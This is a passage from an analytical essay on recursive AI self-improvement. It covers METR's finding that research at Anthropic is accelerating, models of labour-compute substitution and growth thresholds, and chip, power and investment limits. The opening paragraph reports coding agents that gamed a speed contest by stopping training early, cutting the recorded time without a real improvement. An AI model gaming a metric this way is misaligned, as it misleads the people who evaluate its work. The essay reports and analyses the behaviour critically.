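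More repetition doesn't fix a test that rewards the wrong thing. Some of the agents' changes stopped the training run as soon as the model reached the target accuracy. This lowered the recorded time without improving the training method, and the contest's maintainer rejected such changes as brittle. The maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Useful changes can't be told apart from brittle ones by recorded time alone, so a longer search using the same measure would find more useful changes but also more that only work for the contest.

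An agent that improves on one benchmark does not always improve on another. Liu and colleagues took the agent that the Huxley version had evolved on Polyglot and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. It scored 13.3 percent, while the unevolved original scored 16.7 percent. The sample was small, so the drop may be chance, but the agent's 27-point gain on Polyglot clearly did not carry over. The Mendel agent did improve on SWE-bench Pro, to 26.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, it scored twice as high as the original.

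*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question about AI progress in general. It points out that narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, could accelerate even if broad ones that matter across the economy do not.

Even a fair test stops being useful once an agent has solved nearly all of its tasks. The Mendel agent scored 93.2 percent on Polyglot, which left only about four tasks to solve. Nearly every new agent would then score the same as its parent, so the scores could no longer be used to distinguish better agents from worse ones. At that point, as in Avida, harder tasks would help more than extra compute.

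*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and their evaluators together. This could keep the tests difficult, but the evaluators could also degenerate along with the agents, the danger Zenil saw in judges trained on a system's own output. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes choosing changes without benchmark scores. Several children of one parent each try a different change, and the system then reads their code and combines the compatible changes. This saves the computing needed for testing, but the language model's own judgement of code becomes the evaluator.

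Better tests can also require more compute. Checking a NanoGPT improvement takes many training runs of under two minutes each. METR notes that a change to how a company trains its largest models may not show its true effect until the company has spent millions of dollars on training. Because these tests are themselves training runs, a shortage of compute also limits reliable evaluation.

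## AI research inside the frontier laboratories

The coding agents in the previous section rewrote their scaffolds but left the language model inside them unchanged. The laboratories that train the most capable models change the model too. Their researchers and AI agents propose changes to the training method, write the code and run experiments to find out which ones work. The laboratories use the successful changes to train the next model, which is then used as a more capable agent in the same research.

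Cunningham and colleagues treat this loop as a production process with three inputs: human labour, compute for running the AI workers, and experimental compute for testing ideas. The output is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together largely determine how capable the next model is. The studies below measure capability and the speed of research, not how complex the models become.

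Most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its R&D compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar. There are no data on how much compute is used to run AI workers. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Because these inputs rose together, the historical trend can't show which of them was limiting progress.

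### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that this loop is speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

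The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

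METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

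Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see why METR thinks compute, for instance, is not about to become one.

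Mowshowitz also notes that the case for acceleration depends on unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Gregory Lewis's objection that the units of capability scales may be unequal also applies here. The published estimates all suggest some acceleration, but the factor of two is much less certain.

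Anthropic has its own thresholds for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

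### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI help has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer the researchers' speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each normally supplies half the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and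 AI's share of it.

Labour is also only one of the inputs to better algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms improve two to three times faster requires speeding up labour four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of today's labour speed-up is about tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work per day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of around twelvefold.

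In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated a lower figure, starting from an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output (METR, 2026). He estimated researchers' total uplift at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, assuming that they previously spent half their time coding and that coding and other work are moderately substitutable. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code. The new code may also be wordier than the old, which would inflate the eightfold figure. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One participant in the online discussion of the note reported testing more product ideas with AI but not finding good ones any more often.

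Extra experimental compute could account for part of the acceleration. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. But having more good ideas to test makes each experiment more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its compute too. If it quadruples both, progress becomes four times as fast, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Karthik Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50 percent of Anthropic's acceleration once such an expansion is included. METR is confident that training compute was not responsible, but this does not rule out a contribution from the compute used for experiments, which is a different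 part of the budget.

### Can labour stand in for compute?

The dispute over Anthropic's speed-up is partly about whether more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. With equal weights, the formula reproduces the three rows of the table in the first section: the smaller input as σ approaches zero, the square root of the product at σ = 1, and the average as σ grows without limit.

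Take σ = 0.5, equal weights and one unit of each input. Both exponents are then −1, so the formula becomes

F = 2KL / (K + L)

With one unit of compute and one of labour, effort is 1. Ten units of labour raise it to about 1.82, and a hundred to about 1.98. Effort never exceeds 2, even with unlimited labour, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. The table compares this with other values of σ, with compute fixed at one unit.

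| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The columns differ little when labour doubles, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary staff growth which one applies. The difference becomes enormous once a laboratory can run the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers.

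Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per worker, and the size of the shift gives σ. Their estimate of 2.58 means that such a doubling goes with a sixfold rise in compute per worker, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

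They then changed one assumption. Experiments may have to grow as models do, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a frontier one. They therefore used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as the input, and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

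The same history gives opposite answers because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If raw compute is the input, they were shifting towards the input that had become relatively cheaper, which is what companies do when inputs are substitutes. But if the input is frontier experiments, its relative price was rising as its share of spending grew, which suggests companies could not replace it with labour.

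Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The weakest input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were also constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second estimate is meant to measure the importance of an input that is fixed by assumption. Taking training compute into account changed the first estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

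METR's finding provides a rough test of whether σ is 0.5. If it is, and experimental compute kept growing at its old pace, AI labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress. But doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If METR's factor of two is right, then either labour and compute are less complementary than a σ of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also expanded its experimental compute, as Tadepalli suspects. The lower estimate of 1.4, from all developers' models, would require algorithms to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible with a σ of 0.5.

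### A software-only intelligence explosion

A software-only intelligence explosion would be runaway progress in algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu model the speed of algorithmic progress as

Ȧ = θA^φ F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and Ȧ is the rate at which it rises. φ describes how past progress affects further progress, λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. Once AI can fully replace a human researcher, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. F then grows with A, within the limit set by the fixed experimental compute.

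Whether growth explodes depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ > 1.
- If σ equals 1, it explodes when φ + (1−γ)λ > 1.
- If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ > 1.

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. The first sum is 1.1, so growth explodes if labour and compute are good substitutes. The second is 0.8, so growth does not explode at σ = 1, and it cannot explode at lower values of σ. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

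Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden, who wrote several papers on this question in 2025, think software could still advance a long way before compute stops it. Part of their argument is that even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling may be so high that progress speeds up enormously before reaching it. If the two have equal weights, unlimited labour can raise research effort only twofold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, but 16-fold when it is 0.8 and 512-fold when it is 0.9. Davidson expects compute to limit progress mainly in the later stages.

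Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests more carefully, or learning from small models what would happen in large ones. Whitfill and Wu include the last of these as a multiplier. If a laboratory can draw reliable conclusions from runs that use a thousandth of the frontier's compute, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the multiplier as fixed, but the optimists expect AI to raise it.

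The available evidence suggests that small experiments are a limited substitute for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that algorithmic progress in pretraining has run at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, this compounds to about 8-fold in small models and 98-fold in frontier ones. A laboratory that tested everything at small scale could therefore miss much of an idea's value. The finding also means that part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running them on more compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

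This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware but does not refute it. Small experiments can guide research without showing the full size of a gain, as long as they rank ideas in the right order. Some work, such as making code faster, doesn't need a frontier-sized training run. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would pack more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would pack in more than ten.

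People who have followed METR's results still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### When acceleration sustains itself

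Strictly, an explosion means that capability becomes infinite in finite time, which no real system can do. Cunningham and colleagues use a less extreme standard, under which acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant.

If algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a month, it is growing at 10 percent a month. When it reaches 200, a monthly gain of 20 would keep the rate at 10 percent, while a gain of 15 would lower it to 7.5 percent and a gain of 25 would raise it to 12.5 percent. Acceleration sustains itself only if the gains grow faster than efficiency does. In industries from farming to semiconductors, gains have grown much more slowly, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

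AI differs because better algorithms produce better researchers. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × effort gained per point of capability × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The second term is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last term, 6.5, converts efficiency gains into index points, so a 1 percent gain adds 0.065 of a point. If the return to research is about 1, the product of the three terms exceeds 1 only when each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

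From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point has raised research effort by only 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 of a point, which raises research effort by 0.065 × 9 = 0.59 percent and eventually improves algorithms by another 0.59 percent. The next round adds 0.34 percent, and each later round is smaller still. The rounds would stay the same size if each point raised research effort by 15.4 percent.

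The inputs to this calculation are weak, and one of them, yearly progress in algorithms, could reverse the result. Estimates of it range from threefold for pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on compute, which grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows by 1.10 a year on a logarithmic scale. Threefold progress in algorithms is also 1.10, so the return to research is 1. Tenfold progress is 2.30, which makes the return 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, below the 9 percent estimate. The conversion factor of 6.5 would probably have to fall as well, because the same past rise in the index would be spread over more progress in algorithms, but the result could still change.

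The 9 percent figure is uncertain, partly because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Reviewing an Anthropic staff survey in May, METR (2026) criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The calibration also requires data on growth in the number of researchers, for which total headcount is a poor proxy, and on spending on AI workers, which the laboratories do not publish. It also assumes that a point on the index is worth the same at every level, which Lewis would dispute. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say that the return appears to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

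### Does METR's finding change the answer?

METR published its assessment about seven weeks after this calibration, and a doubling of progress might seem to show that the loop has crossed the threshold. It does not, because a loop below the threshold can also speed up progress a great deal. At 9 percent per point, the successive rounds of improvement add up to

1 + 0.59 + 0.34 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.4

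In the long run, algorithms would therefore improve about 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback, as long as the number of people and the amount of compute kept growing at their old rates. That is close to the 2.5 to 3 times needed to double overall progress. METR's result is roughly what one would expect from a strong feedback loop that still depends on growing outside inputs, although its full effect would take time to appear.

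A tenfold uplift in labour does not settle whether the return has passed the threshold either. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a tenfold uplift raises effort by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold. That averages 6 percent per point over 20 index points, well below the threshold, or 15 percent per point over eight. The latest points matter most, because the uplift probably did not grow evenly. If it rose from threefold to tenfold over the last five points, each of those points added about 13 percent to effort. Measuring the uplift at two or three dates, alongside the scores of the models in use, would narrow the estimate considerably. METR's finding makes it more likely that the return has risen above 9 percent, but is not evidence that the return has passed 15 percent.

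The same distinction between speed and self-amplification is central to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. The number is

R = share of the gain that survives × research gain from better AI / rate at which progress gets harder

The first term allows for losses, such as AI-generated ideas that fail their tests or never reach the next model. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and when R is below 1, its effects fade. In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute or staff speeds up every part of the process equally, which leaves R unchanged. A laboratory could therefore double its pace by buying chips without getting any closer to self-sustaining acceleration.

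Development time also limits growth, and more compute can't remove that limit on its own. An improvement helps further research only after researchers have started using a new model that includes it. If R is 1.5 and this takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many experiments the laboratory runs. Faster growth would need a shorter development cycle or a higher R.

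Even a loop above the threshold may stay there only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose two steps of training each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even if the step took no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster, and least with new model designs, which may need large training runs to evaluate.

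Progress at one laboratory also helps the others, through published research, staff who change jobs and shared tools. Burtsev shows that this can take a group of laboratories over the threshold when none of them would cross it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of an equivalent improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Either laboratory alone would be below the threshold of 1, but across the two, each improvement leads to 1.1 more. An assessment of a single company, however good its access, could miss this.

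## The supply of chips, power and money

In most of the earlier cases, someone fixed the amount of resources. Ray gave Tierra 60,000 instructions of memory, and Lenski's team gives its bacteria the same dose of glucose every day. In AI, the supply of chips and power is growing fast, partly because AI systems earn money that pays for more. How much of AI's progress would continue without this build-out depends on whether better algorithms need ever more chips.

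### How fast computing capacity is growing

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026. These chips need over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses.

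The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which would take it to around 50 million by January 2027. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will eventually slow to the same rate. There are signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

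Computing power grows through better chips as well as more of them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000, but Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the total supply. That can't continue indefinitely, because a training run can't use more chips than exist. In a talk on what AI might look like in 2040, a speaker from Epoch AI expected growth to slow from fivefold a year within about two years and thought the slowdown had probably begun.

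Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic a notable exception, but that most of the money the laboratories spend comes from investors rather than customers. The budget for chips therefore depends on what investors expect future models to earn, and it could shrink before any technical limit is reached.

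### Power, factories and local opposition

If each year's chips do 40 percent more computing per watt, increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires 1.8 times as much electricity each year. Starting from 10 gigawatts, AI would need about 57 gigawatts after three years and 180 after five. The world generates around 3,500 gigawatts on average, so AI would need about 5 percent of today's supply after five years and nearly all of it after ten.

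The more immediate difficulty is that power plants and factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation. At the growth rate above, a plant that takes five years has to be planned for 18 times the current demand. Few utilities or chipmakers want to build for that much growth, since they would be left with unused capacity if demand fell short. Developers can shorten the wait by building generators on site, but they still have to wait for the equipment they order.

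Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about a fifth of what the four companies invested in 2025 alone, so opposition has probably moved or delayed more computing capacity than it has prevented. Its effect would be larger if it spread to the places where developers go instead.

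### What the growth is worth in capability

A rough calculation shows how much of AI's progress this supply accounts for. It is an illustration and not a published forecast. The slope of 6.5 from the previous section gives

points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with total capacity, it adds 6.5 × ln 3.3, or 7.8 points a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds another 7.1. The total of 14.9 is close to the rise in the best score, which Epoch AI put at 14 points a year since September 2024.

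| Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 7.8 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 6.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| None | 3-fold | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The close match is weak evidence because it depends on which estimates are used. If training compute has grown 4.5-fold, the total is nearly 17, and if algorithms have improved tenfold, as one estimate has it, the total is almost 23. The slope would then have to be lower to fit the record. The calculation does show that compute and algorithms have probably contributed similar amounts.

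It also shows why the supply has to keep multiplying. Each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, whatever the starting amount, much as each doubling of Geb's limits added the same number of genes. Suppose chip sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then leveled off. The past year's sales would make up 60 percent of all the chips in existence, so another year of equal sales would raise the total by 60 percent and add 3.1 points. The same sales would add 2.1 points the year after that, and only 1.1 in the fifth year.

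### If the number of chips stopped growing

The third row of the table shows the optimistic case for progress on fixed hardware, in which algorithms keep improving at the same rate and capability rises about half as fast as before.

The last row shows the case in which progress in frontier algorithms slows to the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models. A year's worth of gains would then take more than five years.

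Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 achieves nothing. If T then doubles to 20, capability quadruples to 400, because the larger computer can use algorithms that were already available. In such a world, a brilliant automated research team would fill a shelf with methods that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

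They offer this as a possibility but also give a good reason to doubt it. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. A laboratory that knew its supply of chips was fixed would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. The historical difference between small and large models would then exaggerate how much a freeze would slow progress.

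A freeze would also slow research itself, since most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments. In the earlier example, a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year. With compute frozen, its research effort would grow 1.36-fold a year instead of threefold. If the return to research is 1, growth in algorithmic efficiency would eventually slow to the same rate, which is worth 2 points a year. Feedback from AI assistance, at 9 percent more research effort per point, would raise that about 2.4-fold, to nearly 5. Progress on fixed chips might therefore start near 7 points a year and decline, even if the algorithms work equally well at every scale.

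### Capability that pays for its own chips

Treating the chip supply as an outside input leaves out a second feedback loop. Better models earn more money, which buys data as well as chips for larger training runs and more experiments. Wider use of the models also generates more data.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological one, in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In its simplest form, the condition is

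strength of the technological loop + strength of the economic loop > 1

The strength of a loop is the amount of further improvement that an improvement of size 1 produces after one pass around it. Neither loop has to exceed 1 by itself, because their strengths add. If the technological loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loop needs only 0.4 to bring the total to 1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which software research is fully automated, along with 5 percent of the work in other fields. Growth became infinite within six years, which in practice means it speeds up until something outside the model stops it. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow the process, but they don't prevent runaway growth if they are automated quickly enough. Software research is not fully automated today. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that AI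 would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

The laboratories' figures give a rough estimate of the current strength of the two loops. The calibration in the previous section put the software loop at about 0.59, so the economic loop would have to supply the remaining 0.41. One percent more compute adds 0.065 of an index point through larger training runs. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, the same increase adds another 0.043 through experiments that improve the algorithms, for a total of 0.108. Each additional index point would therefore have to bring in about 3.8 percent more money for chips.

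AI companies' revenue growth appears to exceed that threshold easily. If revenue triples in a year in which the index rises by 14 points, it grows by about 7.8 percent per point on a logarithmic scale. That gives the economic loop a strength of 0.85 and brings the sum to 1.4.

This result may be too high, because the calculation credits all of the revenue growth to better models, and some of it would have come anyway as more customers took up existing ones. If only half of the growth was due to better models, the sum would be almost exactly 1. The condition also assumes that twice the money buys twice the chips, as it does for one company in a large market. When every laboratory doubles its budget at once and the factories are full, much of the money goes into higher prices. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to run more slowly than the software one, and the years it takes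 to build a factory or connect a power plant support that expectation.

### Investment and the size of the economy

The same calculation gives a much weaker loop for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If the index rises by 42 points in that time, each point adds about 0.02 percent to output, and the strength of the economic loop is 0.002 instead of 0.85.

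Both figures can be right because AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. They can triple their revenue by taking a larger share of existing spending, even if total output barely grows. Once that share is large, their revenue can grow only as fast as the economy does. The loop then weakens to the level of the second figure, unless AI is by then raising output far more than the executives expect.

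Cunningham and colleagues summarise a forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP*, in which the economist Basil Halperin argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. Halperin also co-wrote the paper on explosive growth.

The limit is fairly close. If each dollar buys 40 percent more computing power every year, increasing computing power 2.5-fold annually requires spending 1.8 times as much each year. Investment of $400 billion in 2025 would then grow to about $13 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. By 2033 it would reach $41 trillion, more than the world currently invests in everything, including housing, roads and factories. Some of the $400 billion had nothing to do with AI, but starting from half that amount would delay these dates by only a little over a year.

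Compute would still grow after that, but much more slowly. If chips improved by 40 percent a year and the economy grew by 3 percent, compute would grow 1.44-fold a year and add 2.4 index points instead of 7.8.

How much total progress would slow depends on whether algorithms need growing compute. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker forecast how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. They assumed that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. Compute and the time horizon had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so under this assumption one must grow in proportion to the other. Under OpenAI's projections of its own compute, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent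 reliability seven years later than if the trend continued.

Under their rule, progress on the index would fall from 14.9 points a year to about 4.5 when compute grows 1.44-fold. If algorithms kept improving threefold regardless of compute, progress would be 9.5 points a year. METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence against a strict version of the rule, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute.

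AI could also remove the limit by making the rest of the economy grow faster. This is the main point on which Halperin's two papers differ, and the evidence on it is poor. Surveys of executives cover only what firms have noticed so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that people value chatbots at considerably more than the companies earn from them, but the companies cannot spend that extra value on chips.

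### A six-week delay

Withholding compute from a single use can have little effect, as a recent decision at Anthropic shows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

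The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

Delaying a training run by six weeks can set progress back by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 13 percent in six weeks, and a run that starts in January can use those improvements. The chips set aside for the run can do other work until it starts. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one, Anthropic loses about two and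 a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days. This simplifies what the group modelled, but the result is about the right size.

Compute is also easy to move between uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that can reallocate compute that quickly can work around a restriction on any single use.

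Lifland expects much more from "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. The table gives his median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

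The estimates assume that the wait applies to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also assume it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. Such a wait lengthens every turn of the feedback loop, whereas the delayed training run only partly interrupts one turn. A cap on all the compute a company may use for AI research would also limit its experiments.

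All these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could matter that much to Anthropic's place in the race even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The estimate may also leave out other causes of slower progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow its models' progress more than the delay itself, since it takes people away from the work that continues while the run is on hold.

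### Four paths for growth

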